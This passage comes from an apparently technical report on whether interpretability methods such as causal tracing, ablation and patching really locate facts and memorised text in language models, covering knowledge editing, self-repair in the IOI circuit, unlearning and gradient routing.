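where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raised this probability from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99.

Facts with a strong trace at layer 6 were very slightly harder to edit at that layer (correlation −0.13), whereas they should have been easier if the trace showed where to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

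The researchers also used $R^2$ to measure how much of the variation in edit success each kind of information could predict. $R^2$ is 0 if a predictor explains none of the variation and 1 if it explains all of it.

| Information used to predict edit success | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changed | 0.947 |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer was known, tracing added 0.1 percentage points. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit, but edits within that range still changed them.

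A possible objection to this test is that edits succeeded too often to leave much for tracing to predict. Average edit success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 0.947 must come from the difference between the last layer and all the others. Hase and colleagues' results for paraphrases partly answer this objection. There, the choice of layer explained only 0.279 of the variation, which left much more for tracing to explain, but adding tracing raised the figure to just 0.303. They also repeated the main analysis on 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where a trace should be most informative, and adding tracing raised $R^2$ only from 0.927 to 0.929. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when they zeroed activations instead of restoring them.

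This is consistent with the averages that Meng and colleagues reported, because middle layers can be a good place to edit most facts even if a particular fact's trace doesn't help in choosing among those layers. Hase and colleagues also say that tracing usefully directed attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### Five kinds of edit

Replacing a fact might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison for five editing problems, some of them closer to what tracing does. They used four methods: ROME, the related method MEMIT (which spreads the change over five layers), fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in $R^2$ among the four methods when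 tracing was added to the choice of layer as a predictor.

| Editing problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noised | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" even more likely | 0.011 |
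| Fact Forcing | Noised subject | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.032 |

Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it shares causal tracing's noised input and its goal of restoring the true answer. Even there, tracing added only about 3 points for the two fine-tuning methods (0.027 and 0.032) and less than 1 point for ROME (0.003) and MEMIT (0.009). Hase and colleagues compared the five problems and concluded that the noised input produced the gain, because Fact Amplification has the same target answer but shows a smaller gain.

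They did not establish why the gain was so small. A likely reason is that the two procedures still supply the answer in different ways. Tracing copies in an activation that the model computed when it could read the subject's name, so it works only where that information normally travels. Fact Forcing adjusts weights until the model outputs "Spain" for a noisy input, and it can add the answer at any layer from which it will reach the output.

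Fact Erasure is a weaker test of storage than it appears, because an edit can score well without locating the fact. The score only measures whether "Spain" became less likely. An edit could achieve that by suppressing the answer at a later layer and leaving the original weights intact, as Holmov and colleagues found with two common methods.

### Why edits succeed at so many layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override others. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 16 to 20 of a model together add 4 points to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 points to the score for "Paris" changes the answer without changing the weights in layers 16 to 20.

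They left this as a hypothesis and noted a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream. They cited a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, as showing that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study as showing that changing the order of layers makes little difference. Both could be right if small rearrangements are harmless and large ones aren't, but the study isn't enough to tell whether a fact could equally well be in any layer.

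Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions. In this report's terms, a trace is evidence about where the model computes the answer, but an edit's success rate does not establish where the capability is computed, stored or acquired.

This also limits what their result shows. Causal tracing doesn't measure storage, although they describe edit success as unrelated to where facts are stored "as measured by Causal Tracing". They found that the place where an answer is computed does not predict where an edit will work. A method that located the stored fact might still be useful for editing, particularly for removing the fact and not just overriding it.

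### Edits at random locations

Editing results are hard to interpret without knowing how well an edit would have worked elsewhere in the model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made that comparison for truthfulness, a broader behaviour than recalling one fact. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people tend to get wrong because of misconceptions.

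Following an earlier method, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They then added a fixed vector to each selected head's output, based on the average difference between true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful and worked much better than editing random sets of 16 heads, so the evidence for a location looked strong at this point.

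But a fixed vector may be far from the best edit possible at a head. Wang and Veitch next trained a small weight change to favour truthful answers and let it act only through chosen heads. It did about as well with the 16 selected heads as with all 1,024, but it often did just as well with random sets of 16. The selected heads probably did better in the earlier experiment because it used the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vector.

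They also tried editing through 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of them matched the edit that used every head, and none of the five had a high classifier score. If the sample is representative, about 200 heads in the model would do the same, so a match can't identify where the model keeps truthfulness. The result is less extreme than it sounds, because the strength of each single-head edit depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer, so the edit could draw on information from the other heads.

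Wang and Veitch concluded that successful edits alone are not evidence of localisation. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage when the model chose between fixed answers, but not when it wrote its own. Their experiment doesn't involve facts or MLPs, but the same reasoning applies. In GPT-J, ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at eight of the nine layers that Hase and colleagues tested, so success at one of those layers is very weak evidence that the fact is stored there in particular.

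### How stable the traced location is

The wording of a prompt can also move the trace, as it did for the Space Needle. Benz and colleagues' tests, published in July 2026, included three sentences about the Eiffel Tower, all of which GPT-2 XL completed with "Paris":

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
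| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

The weights were the same for each wording, so the trace can't have located one fixed place where the model stores the fact. Either the trace followed a computation that changes with the wording, or the model uses a different stored copy of the fact for each wording.

The evidence is thin because Benz and colleagues give layers for only three prompts about the Eiffel Tower and three about the Space Needle. They mention similar patterns for other facts without reporting numbers, and say the variability needs deeper study. All six traces fall between layers 12 and 20 of 48, and they note that results tended to converge on a similar region. A trace may therefore be reliable enough to identify the middle of the network but not the single layer that ROME needs. When they edited Elon Musk's birthplace, the trace pointed to layer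 7 and the software's default was layer 17, but editing either layer gave qualitatively similar results.

The broad region also appears in masked diffusion models. GPT-style models read from left to right, so the last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name, and the peak there might simply result from reading order. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps, and every position can use the text on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced two such models, LLaDA and Dream, alongside two left-to-right models of similar size. They found a peak in the early-to-middle MLPs on the last subject token in all four.

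The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared facts for which both kinds of model were equally confident. LLaDA is the more informative case because its developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of the left-to-right model it was compared with.

Edits to the diffusion models also worked best on the last subject token, in a range of layers that only partly overlapped with the traced range. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by trying different ones rather than relying on the trace. Even at a good location, when answers were several tokens long, editing performance dropped much more in the diffusion models than in the left-to-right ones. The editing procedure had prepared the new fact only for a completely blank answer, but a diffusion model also has to continue from partly filled ones. Including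 partly filled answers in the procedure recovered much of the lost performance at the same location.

### Removing a fact at the lookup stage

The best case for localisation comes from testing whether the old answer does not return after an edit, which is stricter than testing whether the answer changes. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, having found that edits to the components it selected often did no better than training the whole model. But they argue that another way of locating facts does help.

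Their argument depends on dividing recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream, such as the sport that an athlete plays. In the extraction stage, later heads and MLPs turn that information into the next word. Methods that score a component by its effect on the final output tend to favour extraction components, whose effect is strong and direct. If an edit changes only extraction, the sport is still in the residual stream, and the model may still name it when the question is worded differently.

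To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so for that dataset they identified the components that directly affect the output, then the MLPs that act through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their comparisons included fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, and the whole model. Most of the selections contained the same number of parameters.

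In the main task, the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes to incorrect ones. They tested the edits in several ways:

- They asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form. Models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer much more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40 per cent.
- They retrained the edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers.
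- They used classifiers to look for the original sport in the activations. After edits guided by output effects, the classifiers could still read it almost perfectly in early layers. After lookup edits, they found it least often.

The claim that lookup edits are more durable is based on the second result, which comes from one task. Guo and colleagues couldn't use the relearning test to compare methods on their other tasks. When they changed the sport of every player of one game, retraining the model on half the players was enough for it to relearn the rest, whichever components had been edited. Most methods also did about equally well on that task's other measures, with lookup edits slightly ahead on multiple choice. On CounterFact, the forgotten facts didn't return after any method's edits.

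A model may also resist relearning because the old fact is gone or because the new one is strong enough to keep overriding it. The classifier result favours the first explanation, but it is not fully independent evidence. Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers for the sports task by how well classifiers could read the sport there, so an edit to those layers is especially likely to change what a classifier reads. Wang and Veitch found that a similar overlap between selection and testing had made the heads they selected look special. The multiple-choice result is stronger evidence because the edits were trained on a different question format, which avoids this problem. Lookup edits also did best in multiple choice on CounterFact, where no such classifiers were involved.

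Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing doesn't predict whether an edit changes the answer. Guo and colleagues showed that a different method of localisation helps an edit carry over to other question formats and, in one task, survive retraining. Both findings can be true. Guo and colleagues' result also comes closer to the stored sense of location, which requires the same weights to determine the answer across phrasings. But their method identifies whole layers that serve many facts, not the particular weights that hold one athlete's sport. Those layers could easily contain the separate sets of components that Elhelo and colleagues found for different question formats.

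*Navigating by Old Maps* notes that studies of editing and unlearning (training a model to lose specific knowledge) often report a large advantage for localised changes over random ones, but its own experiments in other settings did not find one. It suggests that the advantage depends on the kind of capability. Factual knowledge relies mainly on MLPs, and the MLP components behind a task tend to stay the same during further training, whereas the attention components behind many skills shift. If so, Guo and colleagues' result may hold for facts but not for skills.

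*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examines a different influence, the overlap between a model's representations of the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. With the data and unlearning methods held fixed, models with less overlap lost the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the rest, under all three methods tested. Two edits could therefore be equally well targeted and still do different amounts of damage. An advantage for lookup layers might partly reflect less overlap there, and Guo and colleagues' comparisons were not designed to separate the effect of overlap from that of location.

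*LACUNA* (2026) is more sceptical, citing Hase and colleagues and a 2025 paper on unlearning by Lee and colleagues as evidence that targeting localised parameters is not what makes an edit or an unlearning method succeed. It also points out a circularity in evaluating such methods. If one localisation method supplies the "true" location of a fact, a second can only be tested for agreement with the first, and both may be wrong. The paper's solution is to decide which weights will hold the information before the model learns it.

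## Indirect object identification: why ablation and patching disagree

In factual recall, tracing and editing gave different locations partly because only tracing tests where a model computes its answer. Ablation and patching both test that, but they can still give different locations. The best-studied example is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification.

Most readers expect "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to end with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes such sentences. They generated prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and they scored the model by its logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary"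 minus that of "John".

Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study the model's mistakes, reports that the model got only 79.7 per cent of prompts right. Both studies used the same model, so the gap must come from the prompts or the scoring.

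### The circuit

One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that carries out these steps and sorted the heads into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
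| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same job by finding the information left at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the result to the final "to" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to the same name but lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do little of this normally, but copy the name when the name movers are missing |

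The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, kept every other head's output normal, and let the change reach a chosen target only along direct paths. When the target is the model's final scores, this measures the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the answer.

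Three heads, called name movers, had a large positive direct effect. On average they gave "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

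The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the place where it first occurred. To separate these signals, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The heads' effect therefore depends more on where the repeated name first occurred than on which name it is.

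When Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. But they left the MLPs running, so this result covers only attention heads. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Ablating the name movers

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. Because these heads write the answer, ablating them should have removed most of the difference.

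Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching in the ablated model and found that heads which had contributed slightly to "Mary" now contributed most of the score. The negative name movers opposed the answer less, and one began to support it. The researchers class a head as a backup name mover if it belongs to no other group and its effect after the ablation exceeded 2 per cent, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight backup name movers closely resemble the name movers. Two others copy both names equally, one mainly copies "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

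The 5 per cent loss therefore measures how much worse the model does after the other heads have compensated, and it greatly understates what the name movers contributed in the normal run, when the backups were doing little. Path patching and ablation both concern the computed sense of location, but path patching identifies the heads that write the answer in the intact model, while ablation tests whether the model can still produce the answer without them.

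Gong and colleagues reproduced this result in 2026. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28. The effect of removing the name movers and the eight backups together was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. They then checked whether they could find the backups with their two-stage ablation test, which looks for heads whose effect grows once the name movers are removed.

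The test's score is the chance that it ranks a known backup head above a head that is not a backup, so guessing would score 0.5. The test scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to disturb the model about as much, lowered the test's score to 0.40. The result therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the model.

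The score is high partly because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their effects after removing the same three heads. Gong and colleagues got more independent evidence by removing the name movers while holding the selected heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference then fell sharply, as expected if those heads normally compensate for the missing name movers.

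The circuit is still incomplete even with the backups. Wang and colleagues searched for parts of the 26-head circuit whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. In the worst case, the two differed by 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so components outside the circuit can matter a great deal when parts of it are missing.

### Self-repair in other models

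*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. For each of 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact, it ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing the layer's output at the final token with its output on other prompts. It then compared the layer's direct effect on the leading answer with its total effect, which is how far the answer's logit falls when later layers can change their outputs in response.

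For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, they found two changes that offset the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at middle layers, where they were strongest.

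Some of that 70 per cent comes from the MLPs rather than from backups taking over. The MLPs' share grew with depth, and when the researchers ablated the attention block at layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLPs.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair is caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favor models with backup components. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so it must have at least one other cause. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

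Whole layers are large targets, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, or 60 per cent of the head's contribution.

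They found self-repair in several families of models, mainly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. We therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the model always repairs a fixed share of the damage, such as 70 per cent.

Rushing and Nanda also found that some self-repair needs no backup at all. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the scaling factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, and no later component reacts, then

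$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets 38 per cent of the 0.5 loss, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that scaling may account for about 30 per cent of the self-repair they measured.

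### Patches that use an inactive pathway

Patching can instead overstate a component's role. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the source of the three-unit network described earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how this can happen when a patch changes only one direction within a component's output.

Such a direction can mix two parts: one that differs between the two inputs but doesn't influence the answer, and one that can influence the answer but stays the same on all normal inputs. Patching along this direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, so the answer changes as if the direction had already carried the information.

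In the three-unit network, these parts are the first and second units. Patching each unit separately exposes the problem, because neither patch changes the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda also report examples in real models, in factual recall and indirect object identification. For the indirect object task, they also report a successful subspace patch, using the known circuit to decide where to look.

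Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this account in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argued that the examples from real models resulted from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their patches. Neither objection affects the three-unit example, because its second unit is inactive on every normal input. The disagreement matters more for real models, where it is harder to show that a pathway is normally inactive and not just weak.

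### One model of both errors

Khemais analyses both errors in the idealised network introduced earlier. In the theory, a patch measures a component's contrast, which is the difference between its contributions on the two inputs. An ablation removes the component's level, which is its contribution on the receiving input.

The theory concerns matched pairs of inputs that need the same final answer but require the network to reach it in opposite ways. In Khemais's test task, for example, a small transformer receives a list of keys and values and has to look up the value for one key. A marker indicates whether the next symbol is the key itself or a coded version that the model must first decode. A positive score means the model reads the symbol directly, and a negative score means it decodes the symbol.

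Khemais constructs matched pairs in which patching any single component reverses the choice but ablating any single component doesn't. In the three-component version, each component contributes 1 on the donor input and −0.5 on the receiving input, and the network adds a constant of 0.5, so the donor scores 3.5 and the receiver scores −1. The table gives the receiver's score after each intervention.

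| Intervention on the receiving input | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Decode |
| Patch any one component | 0.5 | Read directly |
| Ablate any one component | −0.5 | Decode |
| Ablate all three components | 0.5 | Read directly |

Each patch adds the contrast of 1.5 to the receiver's score, which is enough to push it past zero. Each ablation removes only a level of −0.5, which leaves the score below zero because the other two components still support the original choice. The construction works for two or more components if the constant keeps the receiver's score at −1. A researcher might conclude that the network depends on every component after running only the patches, or on none after running only the single ablations.

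This disagreement has a different cause from the ones described above. Like the earlier two-component example, this network has no backup, and every component is active on both inputs, so no patch relies on an inactive pathway. The theory doesn't explain why the backup name movers take over or when a subspace patch will give a misleading result.

The theory's name comes from a separate result about "conditional collapse", in which ablating a set of components makes the network treat both inputs in a pair the same way. Suppose the two inputs score 3 and −1, and the ablated components contributed 2 to the first and −2 to the second. Removing them leaves both scores at 1, so the network reads the symbol directly in both cases and gets the coded one wrong. Khemais proves that both scores become the average of the original two exactly when the removed contributions sum to zero across the pair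 and nothing left in the network distinguishes the two inputs.

These results follow by simple arithmetic if the contributions add up, the answer depends on a linear score, and removing one component leaves the others unchanged. These are strong assumptions, and real transformers break the last one because ablating an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais derives an exact expression for the resulting error within one layer, but not for interactions across several layers.

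The disagreement between patching and ablation comes from comparing a contrast with a level, and it would remain if both interventions acted on activations. The ablations in the theory are low-rank edits to weights, which delete one or a few directions from a component's weight matrix. Khemais proves that, for a single component, deleting a direction from its output weights has exactly the same effect on a given input as deleting that direction from its output during the run. In five trained networks, the results of the two kinds of deletion differed by less than 0.00001 logits.

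Khemais tested the theory only on small transformers trained on synthetic lookup tasks. In one of them, patching the output of the first MLP changed the answer in 85 per cent of pairs, but ablating the matching weights left the model correct on 57 per cent of inputs of the kind that received the patch. The theory predicts this pattern for a component that is sufficient but often not necessary.

The collapse result had weaker support. Across 39 choices of components to ablate, the conditions held closely enough to guarantee a collapse in only 10 per cent of cases, although both scores were on the predicted side of zero in 44.5 per cent. In one network, ablating a single head made the model decode symbols it should have read directly. Also ablating the MLP in the same layer had the opposite effect. The idealised theory rules out such a reversal when both ablations meet its conditions, so at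 least one ablation must have failed to meet them.

Khemais also withdrew a claim about predicting when the theory would work. In the first 14 ablations, a cut-off based on the size of the interaction between components seemed to separate the cases that fitted the theory from those that didn't, but it failed on the other 25. Larger interactions still tended to go with worse predictions, but the experiments gave no threshold that could be applied to another network. Khemais leaves tests on a pretrained model to a companion paper and describes their outcome as mixed.

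### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The choice of replacement value matters in this task too. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set heads' outputs to zero, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output as a constant.

They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Every prompt in the original task repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would still contain the information that a name had been repeated. Using three different names removes that information.

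Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The new value is one the component produces in normal use, but the result depends on which input the researcher chooses. McGrath and colleagues found large differences between replacements, and averaged over 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

Rushing and Nanda compared zero, mean and resample ablation on one head of Pythia-160M, using the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. Ablating the head reduced the final scaling factor, and so amplified the remaining contributions, on 100 per cent of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75 per cent with mean ablation and 90.66 per cent with resample ablation. These percentages measure how often scaling helped to repair the damage, but not how much it repaired.

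The effect can be large enough to reverse the result. Rushing and Nanda examined another head in the last layer of the same model, where only the scaling could compensate for its loss. Zeroing the head sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been contributing to that token. With zero ablation alone, the head would have seemed to lower that logit.

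## Memorised text written into known weights

Ablation and patching can give conflicting results for the same trained model, and researchers usually have no known answer to check either result against. They can create one by allowing training to change only certain weights. Whatever the model learns in that round must then come from changes to those weights.

### Two tests of localisation methods

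In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built two tests around memorised text, meaning passages that a model can reproduce almost word for word. They examined only MLP neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models.

The first test, INJ (for "injection"), uses 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had learned from older text, so they could not have memorised these sentences already. For each sentence, the procedure is:

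1. Take a fresh copy of the model and choose 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of its neurons at random, across all layers.
2. Train only the outgoing weights of those neurons, with everything else frozen, until the model reproduces the sentence almost perfectly.
3. Have a localisation method name a fixed share of the neurons in each layer.
4. Calculate recall, the share of the trained neurons that the method named.

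If step 2 trained 300 neurons and the method identified 240 of them, recall would be 0.8. Choosing 0.5 per cent of all neurons at random would give an expected recall of 0.005.

The second test, DEL (for "deletion"), uses passages that the models memorised during pretraining, including poems, Bible verses and mailing addresses. Nobody knows where in the model these are stored. The researchers zero the neurons that a method identifies and measure how many tokens of the passage the model still predicts correctly. With a good method, accuracy should fall on the target passage but not on the other memorised ones.

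Chang and colleagues compared five methods. The simplest ranks neurons by their activations. Zero-Out ablates neurons one at a time. Integrated gradients raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the output's sensitivity to it along the way. Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from techniques for shrinking networks, train a mask over many neurons at once to preserve the passage with as few neurons as possible.

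Hard Concrete did best on INJ. When the researchers trained 0.1 per cent of the neurons and used Hard Concrete to select 0.5 per cent, the selection included more than 80 per cent of the trained neurons in three of the four models. For DEL, the table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers zeroed 0.5 per cent of neurons.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target passage | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia-6.9B, target passage | Pythia-6.9B, other passages |
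|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two tests rank the methods in broadly the same order, with the two mask-learning methods ahead and activations last. But the agreement covers only how well a method finds or ruins the target, because INJ doesn't measure damage to other passages.

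Zero-Out did not get the best results on DEL, even though it scores neurons by the same kind of intervention that DEL uses. The effect of removing many neurons together is not the sum of their separate effects, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

No method was very specific to one passage. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete chose damaged other memorised passages about a quarter as much as the target. In GPT-2 XL, erasing one mailing address often damaged others, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Hard Concrete may be imprecise, or the model may use shared neurons for related passages. DEL has no answer key, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

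Chang and colleagues also compared zeroing 0.1 per cent of the neurons in each of 47 layers of GPT-2 XL with zeroing the same total number in a single layer. Spreading them across the layers erased the target passage far more effectively than zeroing them in any single layer except layer 1, and zeroing neurons in layer 1 also ruined the other passages.

### Why neither test proves storage

INJ measures how well a method recovers an acquired location. The earlier checkpoint is the pretrained model, the later one is the model after step 2, and they differ only in the chosen weights. Grafting all of those weights into the earlier model must therefore install the sentence, and reverting them all in the later model must remove it. This holds only for the whole set. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained weights may contribute nothing, so a method that misses a few of them is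 not necessarily wrong.

As with any graft, the new sentence also depends on weights that didn't change, including the frozen incoming weights of the chosen neurons. A method with a high INJ score may not work as well on ordinary memorised text, because pretraining doesn't confine a passage to a small random set of neurons. Recall was higher with 0.1 per cent of the neurons than with 1 per cent, possibly because the information was more concentrated and so easier to find.

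DEL measures what the model depends on when it runs, so it tests location in the computed sense. Like the zeroing test on the four-component network, it can't distinguish a neuron that triggers a passage from one that specifies its words.

### Particular layers or scattered neurons

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues studied whether image classifiers store memorised examples together in one part of the network. They gave 10 per cent of the training images a random wrong label, which a network can learn only by memorising it.

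Earlier researchers had placed such memorisation in the last few layers, partly because the wrong label could be read from the activations only there. Maini and colleagues examined the weights and found that, during training, the mislabelled images contributed about as much to the updates at every layer as all the correctly labelled ones together. Resetting the final layers to earlier values did little to erase the memorised labels.

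They then reset one layer to its random starting values and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer had not been retrained on those images. The frozen layers must have held enough information to restore the labels. So most individual layers are unnecessary for memorisation, though training may still have stored some information about the mislabelled images in them.

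Tests on individual neurons gave a different result. For each image, the researchers removed the most important neurons until the network changed its answer. For a memorised image, this often took only about five neurons (or channels, the equivalent units in an image network), roughly a third as many as for a correctly labelled image. These neurons were spread over several layers.

The ablation shows which neurons the wrong answer depends on. If the rest of the network favours the right label, removing five neurons could be enough to correct the answer, even if they don't hold the whole wrong label.

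### Gradient routing

Since ordinary training scatters memorised content, some researchers choose the location beforehand. In normal training, the network processes an example, a loss function measures the error, and a backward pass works out how each weight should change to reduce it. These directions of change are called gradients. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, alter only the backward pass. For training example $z_i$, the gradient at a point $v$ in the network becomes

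$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z_i)}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z_i)}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

where $L$ is the loss and the sum runs over the points $u$ that $v$ feeds into. The researchers set each $\alpha$. A value of 1 lets the learning signal through as usual, and 0 blocks it. An activation of 3 remains 3 either way, so the model computes the same output but learns in different places.

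In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients through only one of the many numbers in the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted the gradients for those words. They use the term "absorption" for this tendency of related content to collect in the same place as the labelled examples.

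To remove a capability, they add new neurons to some layers, train the model while steering the unwanted material towards those neurons, and then delete them. A brief further round of training on other text repairs the damage from the deletion. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories. The unwanted material was the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they had labels for only part of it, the method did better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. Absorption would explain this, because filtering leaves the unlabelled stories in the training data.

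### Selective gradient masking, step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted material. Call their weights $\theta_F$ (for "forget") and all the others $\theta_R$ (for "retain"). In one experiment, the reserved part was 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons per layer. Training then depends on how a classifier has labelled each text:

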